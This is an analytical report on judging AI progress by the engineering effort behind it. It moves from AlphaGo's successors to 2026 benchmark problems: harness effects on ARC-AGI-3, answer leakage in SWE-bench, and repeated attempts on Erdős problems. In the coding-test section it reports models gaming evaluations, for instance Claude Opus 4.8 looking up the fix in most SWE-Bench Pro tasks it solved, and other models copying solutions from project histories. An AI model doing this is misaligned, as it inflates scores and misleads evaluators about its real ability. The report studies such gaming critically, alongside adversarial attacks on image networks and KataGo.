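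Mousa gives several reasons why programs that read medical scans have not replaced radiologists. The programs often do worse in hospitals than in tests, and most look for only a few conditions in one kind of image. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let a program make a diagnosis by itself. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Doctors may also order more scans when reading them becomes faster.

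Only some of these reasons support the argument about engineering effort. A program that loses accuracy at a new hospital, or can't recognise a disease its builders left out, has a narrow skill. But insurance rules would protect radiologists' jobs even from a perfect program, so the employment figures are weak evidence about what the programs can do. They are better evidence that people who predict from a benchmark score that a job will disappear overlook much of what the job involves.

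### Performance and competence

A failure can mislead in the same way as a success. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. For example, someone who stumbles over a sentence when tired hasn't forgotten the grammar. Firestone argues that researchers make this allowance for people and should also make it for machines.

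The best examples of image recognition failing outside the conditions it was built for are adversarial images, pictures altered to fool a network. In one famous case, a tiny change made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. People may avoid this mistake partly because their eyes can't register a change that small, so the error doesn't prove that the network never learned what a panda is. A fair test would put the same limits on people and networks.

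Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that people also make more mistakes on pictures altered to fool machines than on ordinary pictures when they see them for less than a tenth of a second. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested people on patterns that look meaningless but that networks label with confidence. Given the network's label and one other to choose from, people picked the network's about three quarters of the time. The networks' answers were therefore less arbitrary than they seemed, although people would be unlikely to call such a pattern a real armadillo or bagel.

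Firestone's distinction separates the two attacks on KataGo. The passing trick depended on scoring rules written for computers. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, and by that convention KataGo would have won. One extra rule about when to pass could also prevent the trick. The trick therefore shows little about KataGo's understanding of Go.

The ring attack is much harder to dismiss. KataGo lost 36 of 50 games to an opponent that a novice can beat, even though it received the whole board, played under its usual rules, and could run ten million simulations for each move, far more than any human player could. Pelrine's wins also show that the attack doesn't rely on information only a computer could use.

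These contests were unequal in one respect, because the adversary could train for as long as it needed against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Nobody can do that to a person. If someone could play millions of games against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol, they might find positions that he always misjudges. However, Lee could work out why he had lost and play differently the next day, while KataGo could not improve until its developer added positions and trained it again. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while opponents are still looking for weaknesses, but none of the programs they tested could learn during a match.

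## The cost of moving a system to a new task

KataGo's extra training against ring attacks was still practice at Go. Moving a program to a different task usually takes much more work. A system's adaptation cost is the extra design work, data and compute that people need to make it do one more task. If that cost is low for many different tasks, the system or the method behind it is general in a practical sense, regardless of its score on any one of them.

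### Discounting a result by the human work behind it

Shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Brundage (2015) argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* that the more people have to fine-tune a system to reach a given level of performance, the less progress it represents. He cited DeepMind's early Atari program as an impressive result because nobody adjusted its settings for each game.

He also thought a system represents more progress if an ordinary user can apply it to a new problem than if a graduate student has to spend months doing so. He warned that a system with human-level performance in any field might have little economic effect if experts had to adapt it to each field at great expense.

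Brundage calls human input and progress "inversely proportional", but this shouldn't be taken as a formula, because it would imply that halving the work doubles the progress and that a system needing no human work represents infinite progress. He also limits the rule to cases where everything else is equal, since people sometimes add work to get better results. His paper suggests measuring effort in research years, adjusted for quality, but gives no figures for any system.

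### Eight resources and two kinds of cost

*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin, Brundage and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea into a more complete method of accounting. It lists eight resources that an AI system may need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. Manipulation covers most hands-on human work, such as teaching a robot. The categories overlap. For example, people labelled the ImageNet photographs, so the labels could count as either manipulation or data.

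They divide the total cost of a system into a system cost, C, which developers pay once, and an application cost for each new task or user:

total cost = C + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Early speech recognition programs needed hours of adjustment for each user, while later ones worked for almost anyone straight away. The later programs cost less to apply to each new user, even if they cost more to develop. As a program is applied more times, its development cost is spread over more applications, so the average total cost per application approaches the average cost of applying the program alone.

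Suppose a team can build a separate program for each task in 12 months of one person's work. It could instead spend 100 person-months on a general system and then 2 more on each task. (These numbers are invented, and both options perform equally well.) The general system becomes cheaper when

100 + 2n < 12n, or n > 10.

| Number of tasks | General system (person-months) | Separate programs (person-months) | Average per task, general system |
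|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 12 | 102 |
| 5 | 110 | 60 | 22 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 12 |
| 20 | 140 | 240 | 7 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,200 | 3 |

For a single task, a general system costs much more than a specialized one. At 100 tasks, it costs a quarter as much as building a separate system for each. If adapting it took 10 person-months per task instead of 2, it would break even only at 50 tasks, and at 12 or more person-months per task it never would. Over many tasks, the cost of adapting the system matters more than the cost of building it.

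A benchmark score for one task doesn't measure how much work it would take to move the system to another. A system that is easy to adapt can get the same score as one that people would have to rebuild.

### How DeepMind's Go programs compare

Users value performance and resources differently. A large company may accept a huge increase in computation for a small gain in performance, while a startup can't afford it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore compare systems using the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Suppose program A scores 90 and costs $10, B scores 80 and costs $5, and C scores 85 and costs $12. A and B are on the front, but C isn't, because A scores higher and costs less.

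They tried to apply this to AlphaGo and its successors, first checking which inputs DeepMind had disclosed. AlphaGo Master, a version of AlphaGo, won 60 online games in a row against professionals.

| | AlphaGo (Fan Hui) | AlphaGo (Lee Sedol) | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
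| Software | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Hardware | No | No | No | No | No |
| Human manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computation | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Performance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

They judged that network facilities and time didn't apply. The "No" for hardware is surprising, because DeepMind published the number of chips its programs used in matches. They presumably counted this under computation.

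The "Yes" for human manipulation is even more misleading. The measure was the strength of the human players whose games a program learned from, so AlphaGo Zero scored zero. This omits the engineers' work, which is what Etzioni and other critics had in mind. Reporting was no better for Atari, where only two of 20 systems came with full information about human manipulation.

Only performance, computation and human manipulation were documented well enough to compare. AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol formed the Pareto front, meaning that no other system in the comparison was at least as good as either of them on all three measures and better on one. The version that beat Fan Hui was not on the front because AlphaGo Zero played better, learned from no human games and was estimated to use less computation. The computation estimate is doubtful because DeepMind never said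 how many chips it used to generate AlphaGo Zero's training games.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered AlphaZero a breakthrough even though it wasn't on the Pareto front, because its method worked for several tasks, while AlphaGo could do only one. They noted that a Go program can play another match with the knowledge already built into it, but engineers may have to replace that knowledge to adapt the program to another game.

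### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero shows how little a team may have to change when the new task resembles the old one. Silver and colleagues used the same network design, search and training settings for Go, chess and shogi. They adjusted only one setting for each game, the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They also changed the method to allow for draws, which don't occur in AlphaGo Zero's version of Go.

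People still had to program the rules of each game for AlphaZero and decide how to represent its positions and moves. Shogi needed the most input planes, partly because players can return captured pieces to the board. AlphaZero's opponents were a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days; Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion.

| Game | Input planes | Moves the network can choose from | Training games | Result of 100 games |
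|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 17 | 362 | 21 million | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |
| Chess | 119 | 4,672 | 44 million | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 362 | 11,259 | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |

The details of this work don't seem to have mattered much. When the team replaced its carefully structured description of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, the programs trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost equally strong. Stockfish, by contrast, relied on a library of openings, tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces, and features such as king safety and pawn structure that experts had refined over decades. Chess was also a real test of the method, because its rules suit convolutional networks less well than Go's do. For instance, a pawn's moves depend on where it stands, and a queen can cross the whole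 board in one move.

Adding chess therefore took little design work, but it took a lot of training. The team trained a separate network for each game from random settings, so the chess network learned nothing from the 21 million games of Go. Marcus pointed out that there was no evidence of transfer between games, whereas people can apply some of what they learn in one turn-based game to another. He added that a person who knows Go can play on a board of a different shape, try to lose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. DeepMind's programs could not do these things without further work.

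*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. This is true of the training method but not of the trained networks.

### Learning without built-in rules

The next version, MuZero, no longer needed programmers to build the rules into its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain that AlphaZero had used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero instead learned three functions:

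- h turns the recent boards or screens into a list of numbers, s, called the hidden state.
- g takes s and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- f takes s and predicts which moves are promising and how well the game will go.

To look ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g and f repeatedly, without running the real game. Training adjusts all three functions so that their predictions over five steps match the rewards the program received, the moves its search selected and the results that followed. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for these predictions, so it doesn't have to look like a Go board.

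MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% of the human testers' level, against 1,921% for the best earlier program. Marcus had complained in 2018 that DeepMind had reported no results for AlphaGo's methods outside games like Go and chess, even on Atari. He expected a system for both kinds of game to need more built-in structure than a system for only one. He was partly right, because MuZero combined AlphaZero's search with ways of handling rewards that came from Atari programs, but it needed less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

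MuZero needed several changes to play Atari games. It received the last 32 screens and actions instead of a board, ran 50 simulations per move instead of 800, and used a different formula to measure its errors. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

Although MuZero is described as learning without the rules, someone still had to supply a working copy of each game, which gave the program the legal moves in the current position and showed who had won. Such a copy is easy to provide for Go or Atari, but a factory or hospital has none, and letting a program learn there by trial and error could be expensive or dangerous.

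### Turning other problems into games

DeepMind later applied AlphaZero's method to problems that aren't normally treated as games. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices the usual way takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices in 7² = 49 multiplications.

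The team turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simpler table, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the player wins by reaching a table of zeros. The player loses a point for every move, so the best game is the shortest. A completed game also proves that the method works, so nobody has to check the method separately.

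AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search, but people rebuilt much of the rest. The game has more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, so the program could consider only a sample of them. The team designed a new network for three-dimensional tables. They also created training examples by working backwards, adding up random simple tables to get a puzzle with a known solution, and made use of the many equivalent ways to write the same problem. Fawzi and colleagues report that these additions made AlphaTensor substantially better than plain AlphaZero. Google DeepMind (2022) also said that the problem differed significantly from traditional games and that the new parts were crucial.

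AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the multiplications needed for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 one from 80 to 76. Both were records in 2022. Communications of the ACM described the results as more theoretical than practical at that point, but the team had also changed the reward to include actual running time, which produced methods that ran faster than human-designed ones on particular chips.

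Moving the system from Go to matrices took a lot of engineering, but little more was needed to move between matrix problems. One network handled all sizes up to 5 × 5, and training on several sizes at once improved its overall performance. Marcus had found this kind of transfer missing from AlphaZero, although here it occurred only within one family of problems.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that looks for faster ways to sort data by treating programming as a game. Each move adds one low-level instruction to a short program, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev had found a faster sorting algorithm, and the developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, adopted its routines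 for sorting short lists.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applied the approach to mathematical proofs. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of Go. The hard part was finding enough problems to practise on, because few existed in this form. The team used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about one million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

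AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together the two systems scored the equivalent of a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The result took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while students get nine hours. AlphaProof still had limitations with other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

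### Whether the Go programs were useful outside board games

Chollet wrote in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. This is still true of the trained programs, since AlphaGo's network can't take a sorting problem as input, but later work has proved it wrong for the method. MuZero appeared in the same month as his paper, and AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof followed. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues on using MuZero for video compression, where a program decides how much data to use for each part of a video.

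DeepMind's successes don't show that the method works for almost any problem, because DeepMind chose problems with exact rules and an automatic way to check the result, and people had to find a way to express each one as a game. There may also have been failed attempts that nobody published. The redesign was small for chess and much larger for matrices, which suggests that the work of adapting the method grows quickly as problems become less like board games.

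The people who did the adapting also included AlphaGo's inventors. David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser and Demis Hassabis co-wrote the original AlphaGo paper and the papers on all five successors. By Brundage's standard, results that depend on a method's inventors count for less than results that other people could get with it. Independent teams did copy AlphaGo Zero for Go, in Leela Zero and KataGo, but that is easier than adapting the method to a new kind of problem.

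### Tasks that need only an instruction

Pretrained language models changed the balance between the two kinds of effort. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and usually train them further to follow instructions. A user can then describe a new task in ordinary words. A shop owner who wants to sort customer complaints by subject can type one sentence and paste in the complaints. With the methods of 2015, someone would have had to label thousands of complaints, then train and test a classifier.

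Someone who applies a language model to a new task doesn't have to do any of the work that DeepMind's engineers repeated for each successor to AlphaGo. The input and output are both text, so nobody has to design a new representation or a list of moves. The user also doesn't have to define a reward and often needs no training data.

Nearly all of the cost is therefore in C, the system cost. Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop, and writing an instruction and checking that it works costs $100 per task. If a separate program would cost $20,000 per task, the model becomes cheaper after

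500,000,000 / (20,000 − 100) ≈ 25,000 tasks.

That is a lot for one company, but not for millions of users. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why it would be a mistake to judge a language model by its development cost alone, as one might judge a program that only plays Go. The argument about engineering effort is weaker against a system that spreads the effort over thousands of tasks. A language model also does much better by Brundage's second standard, because the shop owner doesn't need to be an expert.

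The application cost is rarely zero, though. If the model makes mistakes, someone has to check its answers every time, which can take more work than writing the instruction. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warned about burdens that developers shift to other people, such as the time customers waste on automated telephone menus. A program built for one task may also be faster or more accurate than a language model, so the language model can be off the Pareto front for that task. It can still be an advance for the same reason AlphaZero was.

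A low application cost can also be a misleading sign of general capability. Sorting complaints may take only one sentence because the training data contained many similar examples, or because the developers trained the model on that kind of task. In that case, the developers have already done part of the adaptation, and that work belongs in C. In Chollet's terms, the task is new to the user but not to the developers. The best evidence of general capability would come from tasks that neither the training data nor the developers had covered, but outsiders can rarely identify such tasks because companies seldom publish all their training data.

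## Benchmark-specific work on general-purpose models

A shop owner can give a language model a task in one sentence, but its developers may have spent months preparing it for the tests people use to judge it. They can adapt the harness, the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. They can train the model on tasks like those in the test, and sometimes the test's own answers leak into the training data. They can also use a lot of computation on each problem. In 2026, several organisations measured how much these factors can change a score.

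### The ARC tests

The ARC tests grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper, and the ARC Prize foundation now runs them. According to its *ARC-AGI Series*, the tests require only Core Knowledge, so that developers can't produce skill simply by adding priors or training data. For example, the tests don't use English, because it would favour people who speak it and systems trained on a lot of text.

A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the "before" grids might contain blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap, with the closed ones filled with yellow in the "after" grids. The solver should then fill the closed outlines in the new grid and leave the others alone. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

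ARC-AGI-2 also gave the solver all the necessary information at the start. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize makes each new version harder because AI systems keep improving.

A program can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without being general. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the worked examples in the test puzzles but not the test answers. Vakde reports that it scored 44% on the public test puzzles, better than many large language models, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

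Vakde's network can only solve ARC puzzles, so scoring 44% on them doesn't require general capability. It did learn from only about 1,000 puzzles, which counts in its favour because Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 unsolved only if you leave out large language models, programs trained on masses of artificial puzzles, and programs with human assumptions built in. This suggests that other developers raised their scores with the kind of extra data and built-in assumptions that the test was supposed to make useless.

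For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation measured how quickly people learn by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and they tried about nine games per session. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes anyone who gave up, so it is a higher standard than the typical result of everyone who tried.

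ARC-AGI-3 counts the player's actions, which makes it similar to the Atari tests that limit practice, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all of the games, but that doesn't mean every participant solved every one.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each setting of the model's reasoning effort:

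| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

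The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. A program plays a game through many separate requests to the model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, so it loses anything it worked out but didn't write down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With this adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness.

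Higher spending can't explain the higher scores with the Provider Adapter, because every run that used it cost less than the cheapest standard run. Both kinds of run were still expensive compared with people. Human participants were paid about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the $26,098 spent on the best standard run would have paid for about 2,000 human attempts. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* said in July 2026 that it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that.

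It is debatable whether the Provider Adapter counts as work done for the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features available to any developer, so it isn't specific to ARC games. Human players also remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

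Other harnesses contribute more to a model's results. TNW reports that with a harness Nvidia built, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize credits this result to the model and its tools together, since the human participants could not run code. But Astra wrote those game-specific tools itself, whereas DeepMind's engineers had to write AlphaGo's.

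TNW also found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Those scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points higher. The other 37 points came from changing Astra's harness. Sol might have gained from a better harness too, so the mixed comparison exaggerates how much better the newer model is.

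OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The announcement quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". TNW reported that OpenAI used the score to declare that the era of AGI had begun.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a given action always has the same effect. Much of what people do outside games is less predictable and has no agreed endpoint.

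Most surprisingly, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games. Astra's efficiency is much better evidence of an ability to learn than a win at Go would be, because AlphaGo needed millions of games to become good at Go.

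The number of actions measures only what Astra learned during the game, not what it learned beforehand from text, code and other training. OpenAI may also have trained it on similar small games, and we couldn't tell from the action counts. People also bring years of experience to the games, but they have read far less text. Astra has shown that it can use what it already knows to learn a new game quickly, but not that it acquired that knowledge as efficiently as a person.

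### Leaked answers in coding tests

The effect of training on a test is easier to see when the answers are public. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. In each task, a model has to repair a fault or add a feature, and its solution counts only if it passes a set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created this version in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each task, and AI companies widely used it to report progress.

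The projects' code is public, so the original human repairs could easily end up in a model's training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the tasks. Google's model gave the exact repair from just a task's identification code, and Anthropic's quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

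The researchers also reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name. A programmer could solve the problem correctly and still fail for choosing a different name.

Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score roughly 84%, not much higher than the best reported score at the time, 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 points. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model referred to a feature from a later version of the software. The tests required that feature, though the instructions didn't.

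OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen, and stopped reporting them. The audit proves that the answers had leaked, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result. Some of the 31 successes could have been good guesses, and a model that remembers part of one repair doesn't necessarily know all 500.

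OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time the auditors looked mainly for faulty tasks. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them, and a separate review by experienced programmers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

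If broken tasks were always impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%. But some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. In the automated review, these were only 4.1% of the full set. Counting them as passable raises the maximum to about 77%, so the leading model had probably passed some tasks whose tests demanded details missing from the instructions. It may have guessed the details, remembered them or looked them up.

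Models can look up answers if a project's version history or the internet is available during the test. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports an audit by Cursor, which has its own coding model. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to these sources, the model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already removed the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories.

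The 63% figure makes the score look worse than it was. It means Opus looked up the repair in about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1). When it couldn't look up repairs, its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. A person under time pressure might also look up an answer they could have worked out. Most of the model's skill was real, but 14 points is more than enough to change the order of the leading models.

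### Paying for more attempts at a problem

Developers can't train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore built a mathematics test from open problems posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 of the 652 still unsolved, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

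A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also used, so that a computer could check the proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts at most of the problems, often with more money and different software around the model. Across all attempts, it solved five:

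| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. With n numbers, this doubling pattern gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether there is some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ that the largest number must always reach. Astra proved that there isn't.

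The additional attempts helped because Lean can pick out a correct proof from any number of failures. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 10% chance of solving a math problem on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty. Counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds makes the model look much better, even though its mathematical ability hasn't changed. Repeated attempts are less useful for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, where no program can reliably identify the right answer among twenty.

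Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000. The successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 in total, roughly 2% of that. Astra disproved problem 74 for $47, but that figure alone is very misleading, because each solved problem cost about $44,000 when everything Epoch AI tried is counted.

The main test produced two solutions in 68 attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate a cost of about $10,000 per solution, which assumes that each attempt cost the intended limit of $300, for a total of $20,400. But OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated the cost with Sol's, which were about half as high. Failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each, and the full run probably cost more than $36,000, or about $18,000 per solution.

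The price error also shows how much a score can depend on a spending limit. Astra disproved problem 1 during the main test at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this result because it was over the limit, but with a limit of $500 Astra would have had three solutions instead of two. On the other hand, they warn that writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

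The other four models had the same $300 limit and solved nothing, so money alone wasn't enough to solve these problems. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts with Astra at 56 of the problems it never solved, while every attempt at problems 74 and 126 succeeded. Extra spending helps most on problems that a model can only just solve, such as 548 and 571.

Others soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists solutions to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This count can't be compared with Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions found by anyone, in any number of attempts, at any cost. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI developers announce their successes but not their failures, which makes it impossible to work out a success rate.

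### Sutskever's two students

Some people who helped build the models also suspect that they do better on tests than in ordinary work. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 ImageNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, SSI, told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that he found it hard to reconcile the models' excellent test results with their much smaller economic impact. He described a model that introduces a second bug into a program while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

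One of Sutskever's explanations was that developers train for the tests without quite meaning to. After learning from a huge collection of text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks that people have chosen and a program rewards its successes. Sutskever had heard that all the companies had teams producing new tasks, and he thought people took ideas from the tests because they wanted good scores when they released a model.

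Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then create more.

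The comparison makes the same point as Chollet's formula, because the two students have similar skill but very different amounts of experience. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", but he didn't explain what "it" is.

Sutskever's broader claim was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepted that evolution might explain how quickly people learn to see and move. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them better than models do. He inferred that people have a better general method of learning, not just more useful inborn knowledge. This is a reasonable argument against attributing all of people's learning efficiency to evolution, though people may also use older abilities, such as language and a sense of space,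 when they learn mathematics.

He gave no measurements for any of this, and what he knew about other companies' training was partly hearsay. His company also depends on investors who believe that the usual methods aren't enough. The OpenAI audits later supported part of his explanation by showing that the models had been trained on some test problems, but they didn't show that developers had chosen practice tasks to resemble a test.

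Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was similarly sceptical in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He said this would be the decade of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), not the year of agents. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought AGI was at least a decade away and that many companies were exaggerating what their agents could do. These judgements are about the pace of progress, so they support Sutskever's claim about generalisation only indirectly.

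Both men spoke before Astra existed. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the broadest version of Sutskever's claim, since it learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did. He could still point out that Astra was trained on far more text than any person has read. He told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. Short games with fixed rules can't test whether that is true of work that lasts for months.

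### What high scores on many tests can show

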